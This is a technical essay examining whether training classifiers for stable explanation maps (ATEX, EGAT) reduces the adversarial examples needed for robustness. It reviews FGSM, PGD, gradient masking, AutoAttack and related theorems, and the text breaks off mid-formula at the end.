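# Do defences that stabilise explanations need fewer adversarial examples?

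## Adversarial training, explanation maps and how the cost is counted

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. An attacker who can compute how the classifier's output depends on each pixel can often change the assigned class by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, developers generate such examples against their own model throughout training and train it on them with the correct labels. This method has held up better than most other defences, but it usually takes several times as much computation as ordinary training because the adversarial examples have to be generated.

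A separate line of research studies explanations, here meaning heat maps that show which pixels mattered to a classifier's decision. These maps are fragile too, because an attacker can change the map without changing the decision. In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed a training method called ATEX (Adversarial Training on EXplanations) to make the maps stable. They also claimed that a model trained with ATEX needs fewer adversarial examples to reach a decent defence, though whether that is true depends largely on what one counts.

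### Adversarial examples and how to train on them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a neural network misclassify an image by adding a barely perceptible change. They computed the change by maximising the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data.

In symbols, a classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. If $x$ belongs to class $y$, then $x'$ is an adversarial example when

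$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm here is the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is its limit. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers commonly set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness.

Why should such small changes be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that also yielded a cheap attack. Take a linear model with weights $w$ over $n$ pixels. Adding $\eta$ to the input shifts the output by $w^\top\eta$, and if no pixel may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest shift comes from $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. That shift equals $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so it grows with the number of pixels although no single pixel moves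 any further. Goodfellow and colleagues then treated a neural network's loss $L$ (the penalty for wrong answers that training tries to reduce) as roughly linear near $x$, and took the same kind of step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one gradient computation per image, whereas the attack that Szegedy and colleagues used solved an optimisation problem for each image and was too slow to repeat inside a training loop.

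The direction of a change to the input matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with ordinary training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at $\varepsilon=0.25$ (on a 0–1 scale), and adversarial training reduced this to 17.9%. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random noise of the same size instead, the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. This is a reason to spend computation on generating adversarial examples rather than train with random noise.

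Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's job: find the permitted change $\delta$ that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the developer's: choose weights that keep the loss low even so. FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, in one step. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps:

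$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that exceeds the perturbation limit back to that limit. During training, the developer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples and moves on to the next batch. The weights have changed by the time the same image is used again, so the developer runs a new attack on it.

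Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this alternation. Under the theorem, the loss gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for real networks, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and $\varepsilon=8$. The model classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At the same perturbation limit, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so measured robust accuracy varied by about ten points depending on the attack.

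### Explanation maps and their stability

The simplest explanation map is an input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced an early version for image networks, under the name of a class saliency map. If $f_c(x)$ is the model's output for class $c$, the map is

$$\phi(x) = \nabla_x f_c(x),$$

with one number per pixel, which gives the rate at which the output for class $c$ changes as that pixel gets brighter. What usually interests people is the size of each entry relative to the rest, $|\phi_t| / \|\phi\|_1$ for pixel $t$. FGSM follows a closely related gradient, which is why anyone suspected a connection between explanations and adversarial training in the first place.

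Raw gradient maps look noisy, and there are many alternatives. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the change in that pixel's value. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer. It weights each channel's activations by the channel's average gradient, sums the weighted activations across channels and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

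Explanation stability means that similar inputs get similar maps. Tang and colleagues define it at an input $x$ by the quantity

$$\min_{\gamma>0}\;\max_{\Delta x}\;\big\|\phi(x+\Delta x)-\gamma\,\phi(x)\big\|_2 ,$$

with $\Delta x$ ranging over small changes. Despite its name, a *low* value means a stable map. The factor $\gamma$ is there because multiplying every entry of a map by the same positive number leaves the ranking of the pixels alone. There is a slip in the formula, though. As written, one $\gamma$ has to serve for every $\Delta x$, and then even the model case that Tang and colleagues offer, $f(x)=\sigma(w^\top x)$ with $\sigma$ an increasing curve, doesn't reach zero, because the rescaling differs from one $\Delta x$ to the next. They evidently meant $\gamma$ to vary with $\Delta x$. In their experiments they sidestep the issue and compare maps by rank correlation and by how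 many of the top $k$ pixels stay the same.

For a small change $\Delta x$ in the input, $\phi(x+\Delta x)-\phi(x)\approx H\Delta x$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $f_c$. The map's stability therefore depends mostly on the curvature of $f_c$. A linear model has no curvature, so its map is perfectly stable.

A model with a stable explanation map can still be very easy to fool. Logistic regression, which passes a linear score through an increasing curve, is an exact example of the case above, because its map points along the same line at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM raised the error to 99%. So a stable map alone does not protect the prediction. Tang and colleagues make a different claim that is harder to dismiss, which is that stability makes later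 adversarial training more effective.

### Four ways to count the cost

Papers on efficient adversarial training report at least four quantities: the number of adversarial examples generated, the number of attack steps (gradient computations used to make those examples), the number of passes over the training data, and wall-clock time. A method can reduce one of these while increasing another.

Suppose a developer makes ten passes over 50,000 training images and attacks every image once per pass. This produces 500,000 adversarial examples whichever attack the developer uses. By convention, the count includes images on which the attack failed. Generating the examples takes 3.5 million attack steps with seven-step PGD and 0.5 million with FGSM. Updating the weights takes another gradient computation per image per pass, which ordinary training also needs.

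| Ten passes over 50,000 images | No attack | FGSM | Seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Attack steps | 0 | 0.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Gradient computations for weight updates | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |
| All gradient computations | 0.5 million | 1 million | 4 million |

FGSM and PGD use the same number of adversarial examples (first row), but PGD needs four times as much computation as FGSM and eight times as much as training without an attack (last row). Replacing PGD with FGSM can therefore cut computation by three quarters without reducing the number of adversarial examples. However, models trained on one-step examples can abruptly lose their resistance to PGD, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The number of examples also drops tenfold if the developer makes one adversarial copy of each image at the start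 and reuses it on every pass, but the model changes during training, so by the later passes those copies target an outdated version of it.

Wall-clock time includes work that the other three measures miss. In *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) list a training time of 91 seconds for adversarial training with PGD and 757 seconds for ATEX. They note that ATEX makes no adversarial examples, since it perturbs the images at right angles to the gradient rather than in the worst direction. Counting only adversarial examples would therefore leave out the stabilising stage, which on these figures takes substantial time. However, training times are hard to compare between papers because they depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written.

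### Two readings of "fewer examples"

Even with the unit settled, an experiment can measure either how robust a model becomes after a fixed number of adversarial examples or how many it needs to reach a fixed robustness. Only the second measures whether a defence needs fewer examples, but papers regularly report the first as if it were the second. Tang and colleagues, for example, claim "fewer adversarial training samples" from an experiment that held the number at 50,000 throughout.

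An invented example shows why this matters. Two models go through the same adversarial training, one from an ordinary start and one after a stage that stabilised its explanations. Their robust accuracy rises like this:

| Adversarial examples | 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 0% | 30% | 38% | 45% | 48% |
| Stabilised start | 10% | 36% | 40% | 42% | 43% |

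With 50,000 examples, the stabilised model is six points ahead of the ordinary one, but whether it needs fewer examples depends on the target. It reaches 36% with 50,000 examples, while the ordinary model needs about 87,500 (by linear interpolation between the table's entries). To reach 45%, the ordinary model needs 200,000, and the stabilised model still falls short with 400,000. An experimenter who stops at 50,000 therefore can't tell which model would need fewer examples to reach a higher target.

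The problem remains even if the curves never cross. The ordinary model gains eight points between 50,000 and 100,000 examples, but only three between 200,000 and 400,000. A lead of a few points could therefore equal a few tens of thousands of examples or a few hundred thousand, and a single measurement can't show which. To answer the second question, an experimenter has to vary the number of adversarial examples, choose a target in advance and record how many examples each model needs to reach it.

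The number of *original* training images that robust learning needs is a third quantity, which sounds similar but has little to do with either question. It is usually called sample complexity, which the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) defines as the number of training samples required for a given level of performance. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied it in a deliberately simple model. There are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each data point is drawn from a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions centred on $y\theta^*$, with $\|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt d$ and a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$ in each coordinate. One labelled sample $(x,y)$ is enough for ordinary accuracy, because with high probability the linear classifier with weights $yx$ errs at most 1% of the time. For the same accuracy under attack, averaging on the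 order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ samples is enough, and no learning algorithm can do well with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$.

The reason is that a small sample leaves the learner unsure where the two centres lie, and an attacker can exploit that uncertainty. One fixed shift, within the limit at every pixel, makes the two classes look alike given what the learner knows. Results on real data were similar. When Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers), reaching any given level of robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, a PGD-trained network correctly classified almost all the training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images.

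No training method can get around their lower bound in that model, so the bound limits what stable explanations can achieve. But it does not determine how many adversarial copies a developer must make of each image, because it counts original images, and a developer who makes many copies of 50,000 photographs still has 50,000 originals.

### Gradient masking and strong attacks

All of this assumes that robust accuracy has been measured correctly, which is easy to get wrong. Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, so if that attack misses adversarial examples that exist, the score overstates the model's robustness. The most common reason is gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail because the model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples. Stabilising a model's explanations deliberately changes its input gradients, so methods that do this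 deserve more suspicion here than most.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how easily a gradient attack can overstate a model's robustness. Most attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, that gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying all the model's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in the study scored 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks. An experimenter who used the first attack to count how many adversarial examples a model needs to reach 60% would have wrongly concluded that this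 model needed fewer.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two that didn't rely on masking. The paper also lists warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, an attack that doesn't use gradients beats one that does, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, or raising the perturbation limit doesn't make attacks more successful. These checks help, but a defence can pass them and still owe its apparent robustness to masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present such a defence in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives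 a False Sense of Security*.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps and check progress at set points. If too few steps have raised the loss, they halve the step size and return to the best input found so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of class scores, which stays the same when the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

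Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for eight. The model from Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, to 44.04%. A small drop like this would be expected when a stronger attack is run on a model that was soundly evaluated the first time.

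AutoAttack was proposed as a minimum test for new defences, and gradient masking has remained a problem since. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence with random preprocessing whose loss surface was so jagged that plain gradient steps were unlikely to find adversarial examples. Two existing tests for masking would have exposed the problem in the original evaluation.

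## Theoretical arguments that stable explanations save adversarial examples

The theoretical argument for the ATEX claim is based on curvature. A model with stable gradient maps has low curvature, which makes the worst-case perturbation easy to find. Good proofs and measurements support these two steps. The conclusion that adversarial training then needs fewer adversarial examples is much less certain, and none of the theorems discussed below proves it for a deep network.

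### Why low curvature makes one attack step enough

The approximation $\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\approx H\delta$ from the previous section links stability to curvature for small moves $\delta$. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derived a version for larger moves. If the size of the Hessian never exceeds $H^*$, the map changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of the path from the old input to the new one. They wanted to stabilise maps, so they reasoned from low curvature to stability. The argument for ATEX goes from stability to low curvature, which is also valid. If no small move changes the map much, then $H\delta$ is small for every $\delta$, so $H$ must be small.

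Curvature matters to an attacker because it limits how far a gradient can be trusted. To second order,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta ,$$

with $H$ now the Hessian of the loss. A one-step attack uses only the gradient term, which costs it little if $H$ is small.

A two-dimensional example shows how much is at stake. Suppose an attacker may move the input anywhere within a circle of radius 1, and the loss rises by

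$$G(\delta)=\delta_1+\tfrac{h}{2}\,\delta_2^2 .$$

The gradient at the starting point lies along $\delta_1$, and $h$ is the curvature at right angles to it. A full step along the gradient gives a gain of 1, and a full step at an angle $\theta$ from it gives a gain of $\cos\theta+\frac h2\sin^2\theta$. The gain is greatest at $\theta=0$ if $h\le 1$, and at $\cos\theta=1/h$ if $h>1$. The curvature $h$ also determines how stable the gradient is. After a sideways move of length 1, the gradient is $(1,h)$, whose cosine with the original gradient is $1/\sqrt{1+h^2}$.

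| Curvature $h$ | Worst points, measured from the gradient | Gain at a worst point | Gain from one gradient step | Cosine after a unit sideways move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 60° either side | 1.25 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 75.5° either side | 2.125 | 1 | 0.24 |

With $h=0.5$, the gradient hardly turns and a single step is optimal. With $h=4$, it turns most of the way round, and a single step achieves less than half of the available gain. Taking more steps from the original input doesn't help when $h=4$, because the gradient has no component perpendicular to the $\delta_1$ axis at any point on that axis. The attack has to start slightly off the axis, and it then reaches whichever worst point is nearer.

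If the gradient has length $a$ and the perturbation limit is $\varepsilon$, the single step is optimal as long as $h\varepsilon\le a$. So a model can be close enough to linear for a one-step attack at a small limit but much too curved for one at a larger limit.

This reasoning carries over to real networks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line within the perturbation limit:

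$$\rho(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla L(x)\big| .$$

(They write it as $\gamma$.) They proved that no permitted perturbation changes the loss by more than $|\delta^\top\nabla L(x)|+\rho$. The definition also implies that FGSM falls short of the worst-case loss by at most $2\rho$, because the straight-line prediction is highest at the FGSM point. The true loss there is at most $\rho$ below this maximum, and the loss at any other permitted point is at most $\rho$ above it. If the loss gradient changes by no more than $s$ within the limit (summing absolute changes over all pixels), then $\rho\le\varepsilon s$, so a stable enough gradient guarantees that one FGSM step comes near the worst case.

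That last bound doesn't use the Hessian, which makes it useful for the many networks with ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones. Such a network's output is made of linear pieces, so its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, even though its gradient jumps where the pieces meet. For these networks, "low curvature" has to mean that the gradient changes little over a distance comparable to $\varepsilon$. Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation to it.

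The measurements fit the theory well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples and found that the curvature of its loss fell sharply. At $\varepsilon=4$, the original model kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.2% under twenty-step PGD, while the fine-tuned model kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. They point out the paradox that the robust model is in one sense easier to attack, since the simple FGSM attack is now almost as strong as the more elaborate PGD.

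They also measured the direction of the curvature, and the results show that the example above is somewhat pessimistic. In the example, all the curvature is at right angles to the gradient. In the real network, the average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, against about 0.02 for two random directions. Curvature along the gradient changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so it doesn't create new worst points to the side. If the loss gradient has the same direction everywhere within the limit, FGSM finds the exact worst case however curved the loss is along that direction. Tang and colleagues were therefore right, at least for this purpose, to ignore changes of scale when they defined stability.

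### From an easier attack to fewer adversarial examples

If one step does find the worst case, a developer can use FGSM instead of PGD, which saves attack steps but not adversarial examples. Fewer examples would be enough only if each one helped more in a model with stable explanations.

Tang and colleagues sketch a reason. Training on one adversarial example moves the decision boundary so that this example no longer works, but the attacker can still push the input in another direction. In the example with $h=4$, training against one of the two worst points may likewise leave the other unchanged, in which case the developer needs another adversarial example. With $h=0.5$ there is only one worst point, so this problem doesn't arise.

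Whether the gain at the second point stays high depends on what the training update changes. If the update lowers $h$ from 4 to 3, the gain at both of the old worst points falls from 2.125 to 1.66, so one adversarial example is enough to reduce both. If the update instead adds $-0.5\,\delta_2$ to the loss, the gain falls to 1.64 at the upper point but rises to 2.61 at the lower one. A deep network can change in either way, and the stability of its explanations before training doesn't determine which.

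Stability is enough to make a one-step attack strong, but it isn't necessary, because an unstable explanation needn't mean several attack directions. If the curvature has the opposite sign, the loss rises by $\delta_1-\frac h2\delta_2^2$. With $h=4$, the cosine between the gradients before and after a unit sideways move is still 0.24, so the explanation is exactly as unstable as before. But the only worst point is straight ahead, and a single step reaches it.

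Low curvature might save examples in another way, by giving the model a head start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analysed the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that changes a prediction, assuming that the loss is quadratic near the input. If the loss has to rise by $c$ before the model errs, and $\nu\ge0$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, then

$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|\nabla L\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|\nabla L\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

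With a gradient of length 1 and $c=1$, this guarantees a distance of 0.83 for $\nu=0.5$ and only 0.5 for $\nu=4$. A model that starts out more robust may need less adversarial training to reach a modest target. But this comparison assumes that both models have gradients of the same length. If the gradient of the $\nu=0.5$ model is three times as long, its guaranteed distance drops to 0.32, below the more curved model's 0.5. ATEX's definition of stability doesn't limit the gradient's length, so a model that meets it isn't guaranteed to start out more robust.

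Stability also has to last through adversarial training. Qin and colleagues measured $\rho$ on CIFAR-10 networks during adversarial training at $\varepsilon=8$. When training used four or more PGD steps, $\rho$ was of the order of 0.1, so FGSM could miss only a few tenths of a unit of loss. With one or two steps, $\rho$ was of the order of 10, and the guarantee was too loose to be useful. Training with so few steps had evidently let the networks become more curved, since a network can lower its loss on one-step examples by bending the loss surface so that a single step no longer finds the worst point. Nothing in ordinary adversarial training stops a network that begins with stable explanations from doing the same. On this argument, gradient-alignment penalties are a safer design than ATEX, because they act throughout adversarial training, whereas ATEX stabilises the model only beforehand.

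### The theorem in the ATEX paper

Tang and colleagues support their claim with a theorem of their own, which connects the explanation to the attack. Take the explanation map to be the gradient of $f_c$, the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Take the attack to be a single gradient step without FGSM's sign operation. For the cross-entropy loss,

$$\delta=\nabla_x L=-\nabla_x\log f_c(x)=-\frac{1}{f_c(x)}\,\nabla_x f_c(x)=-\frac{1}{f_c(x)}\,\phi(x).$$

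Since $f_c(x)$ is positive, the perturbation points exactly opposite to the explanation map. This is all of Theorem 1 and its proof, and both are correct. The paper concludes from the theorem that a prediction with an unstable explanation could be open to attack in multiple directions, "thus requiring doing more iterations of adversarial training".

The conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem holds at a single input, for any model whose output is differentiable there. It applies equally to models with stable and unstable maps, so by itself it can't show that one needs less training than the other. It does imply that if the map changes between two nearby inputs, the direction of a one-step attack changes too. But the paper doesn't explain how an update changes the model, which it would need to do to derive a number of training rounds. The argument's first step also fails, because the reversed-curvature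 example shows that an unstable map doesn't guarantee several successful directions.

Tang and colleagues drop the sign operation in their theorem but use FGSM, which includes it, in their experiment. This mismatch matters less than it may seem because, to first order, a wrong sign on pixel $t$ reduces the attack's increase in the loss by only $2\varepsilon$ times the size of that pixel's gradient, which is little when the gradient is small. The signed and unsigned steps can still point in quite different directions. In a 784-pixel image with nearly all of the gradient in one pixel, the cosine between them is about $1/28$, provided that the other entries are small rather than exactly zero. A tiny change in the map can also flip the signs of many small entries and so alter the FGSM perturbation a great deal.

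The choice of output is a more serious restriction. Many explanation maps use the raw class score (the logit) rather than the probability. The cross-entropy loss depends on the scores of all the classes, so the explanation of one score no longer lies along the attack direction. A model could then have a stable map for its predicted class while the gradients of rival classes' scores, which the attacker also uses, change rapidly.

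### Training for stable Integrated Gradients

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. For a class of simple models, they showed that training for stable explanations is the same as adversarial training. If that held for deep networks, a developer who had trained for stability would already have done the adversarial training.

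Their theorem covers models with a single layer of weights $w$, two classes $y=\pm1$ and a loss of the form

$$L(x,y)=\psi\big(-y\langle w,x\rangle\big),$$

where $\psi$ is convex, never decreases and has a derivative almost everywhere. The usual losses for logistic regression and support vector machines qualify. Let $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ be the Integrated Gradients attribution of the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$, with one number per pixel. Theorem 5.1 is the identity

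$$L(x,y)+\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\|_1=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y).$$

The left side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for unstable explanations, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises.

A short calculation shows why the two sides are equal. For a one-layer model, the total size of the attribution is the average slope of $\psi$ between the two inputs, multiplied by $\sum_i|w_i(x'_i-x_i)|$. The sum can't exceed $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Because $\psi$ is convex, its average slope is greatest when the attacker increases its argument as much as possible. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction $-y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ achieves both maxima. The penalty then equals the increase in loss, so adding the clean loss gives the adversarial loss. For example, with weights $(2,-1)$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, the hinge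 loss $\psi(z)=\max(0,1+z)$ and an input with $y\langle w,x\rangle=1$, the clean loss is 0, and the penalty and the adversarial loss are both 1.5.

The weak point of this argument is its definition of "stable". Chalasani and colleagues first define stability naturally, by how much the attribution of the model's *output*, measured from a fixed reference image, changes when the input changes. They then replace the output with the loss, and the difference between two attributions with the attribution from one input to the other, $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$. They argue informally that neither replacement changes much. But the new definition already includes robustness of the prediction, because the attributions in $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ add up to the change in loss between $x$ and $x'$, so a penalty on their size is largely a penalty on how far an attacker can raise the loss.

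ATEX defines stability differently, in a way that ignores scale. By its definition, every model the theorem covers already has perfectly stable explanations, as logistic regression does. A developer applying ATEX's criterion to these models would find nothing to improve, although some of them are very easy to fool. The equivalence therefore can't support ATEX, even for the models where the equivalence holds.

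Using the penalty doesn't save any computation either, because it contains a maximum over all permitted inputs, and the input that attains this maximum is the adversarial example. For one-layer models, a formula gives that input, so neither kind of training has to search for it.

The theorem doesn't cover deep networks because their loss isn't a function of one weighted sum. The direction that raises the loss fastest changes from point to point, and a pixel that raises the loss at one point on the path may lower it at another. Chalasani and colleagues' experiments with deep networks tested a separate question, whether adversarial training concentrates the attributions on fewer pixels.

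Part of the identity still holds in deep networks. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the change in loss in any network for which the path integral makes sense, and the sum of their absolute values can't be smaller than that change. The left side of the identity is therefore always at least as large as the right, so a low value on the left guarantees a low adversarial loss. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) develops this relation and recovers the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues as a weak special case of training for stable attributions. This is discouraging for saving computation, because training for stable attributions requires a search over nearby inputs, as adversarial training does, and also has to compute and differentiate the attributions.

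### The EGAT generalisation bound

Theory of a different kind comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. Their method, EGAT, adds explanation terms to adversarial training itself, and they give a bound on how well the result carries over to new data. They assume that the model's output changes by at most $\kappa_f$ times the distance that the input moves (it is "$\kappa_f$-Lipschitz"), and that its explanation map changes by at most $\kappa_\Phi$ times that distance. Their loss for one image is

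$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbf 1[\text{wrong class at }x+\delta]+\frac{\alpha}{G}\,\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\|_2\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the explanation map, $G$ is the largest size that the map can have, $\alpha$ sets the weight of the explanation term, and the first term is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. With probability at least $1-\eta$, they state,

$$R\;\le\;\hat R+O\!\left(\frac{(\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi)\sqrt d+\log(1/\eta)}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

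Here $R$ is the average loss on new data, $\hat R$ is the average on the training set, $d$ is the number of input features and $n$ is the number of training inputs.

A smaller $\kappa_\Phi$ means a more stable map, so the formula seems to imply that stable explanations reduce $n$, the number of original images needed for a given guarantee. This number doesn't include the adversarial copies that a developer makes of those images. The bound also takes the maximum over $\delta$ as given and doesn't account for the work of finding it. At best it is a result about sample complexity, like that of Schmidt and colleagues.

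The proof, which Chen and colleagues present as a sketch, also has gaps. It treats both terms of the loss as Lipschitz in the input, but the error term jumps from 0 to 1. Inputs on opposite sides of that jump can be arbitrarily close together, so the error term has no finite Lipschitz constant. The standard fix is to replace the jump with a ramp, but the bound then depends on the ramp's width. The sketch also goes directly from a Lipschitz constant to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, which requires further restrictions on the models. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the error generally shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, so for images it hardly shrinks at all.

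Even taken at face value, the bound is loose. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the type of network they use, $\sqrt d$ is about 388. With 15,000 training images, $\sqrt n$ is about 122. The extra term is then more than three times $\kappa_f+\kappa_\Phi$, up to an unspecified constant, but an error rate can't exceed 1.

Nor does the bound favour EGAT over ordinary adversarial training for a given model. Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the explanation term from the loss, and $\kappa_\Phi$ disappears from the bound with it, so the guarantee gets tighter. EGAT comes out ahead only if its training produces a model with sufficiently smaller constants. Chen and colleagues make the case for this with a lemma about images that differ only in the background. If the background moves by a distance $b$, the output changes by at most

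$$\|\nabla_{\text{bg}}f\|\,b+\tfrac12\kappa_\Phi\,b^2,$$

where $\nabla_{\text{bg}}f$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to the background. This is the curvature argument again, and it is sound when the explanation map is the input gradient. They then reason that EGAT penalises changes in the map and so must end up with smaller values of both quantities. That is plausible, but it is a prediction about training and not a consequence of the lemma. It is also less direct than it looks, because EGAT's training uses Grad-CAM maps, and a stable Grad-CAM map doesn't bound the curvature with respect to the input.

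### What theory can say about the number of training rounds

None of these results is about the number of rounds of adversarial training. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) counted rounds in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate. Linear classifiers have perfectly stable explanations, so if stability alone kept the number of rounds small, it would always be small in this setting.

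It isn't. Charles and colleagues measure robustness by the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Call the largest possible margin $M$, and let the attacker move each point by up to $\varepsilon<M$ in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Suppose that in each round the developer adds new adversarial examples to the training set and then picks *any* linear classifier that gets all the original and adversarial points right. On a data set of just two points in $d$ dimensions, the margin can stay at or below a given $m\le\varepsilon$ for every round $t$ up to

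$$t\le\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,m^2}{(M+m)^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is a constant. The number of rounds can therefore grow exponentially with the dimension.

The reason is very close to the sketch in the ATEX paper. Let $w$ be a classifier of length 1 with a small margin $m$. Its adversarial examples are the two training points, each moved by $\varepsilon$ towards $w$'s boundary. A new classifier $w'$ with the same margin classifies them correctly as long as $\varepsilon\langle w',w\rangle<m$, so it only has to point in a sufficiently different direction. In high dimensions there are exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions, so each round of training can produce a classifier that resists every old attack but is open to a new one. Each classifier's explanation is perfectly stable as the input moves, but the explanation can change completely from one training round to the next,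 and that change requires new adversarial examples.

Gradient-based updates remove the problem. Charles and colleagues show this most simply with a version of the perceptron, a classic algorithm that changes its weights only when it makes a mistake. Their version makes a change whenever an attacker could cause a mistake. If all inputs have length at most 1, it stops after at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{M-\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

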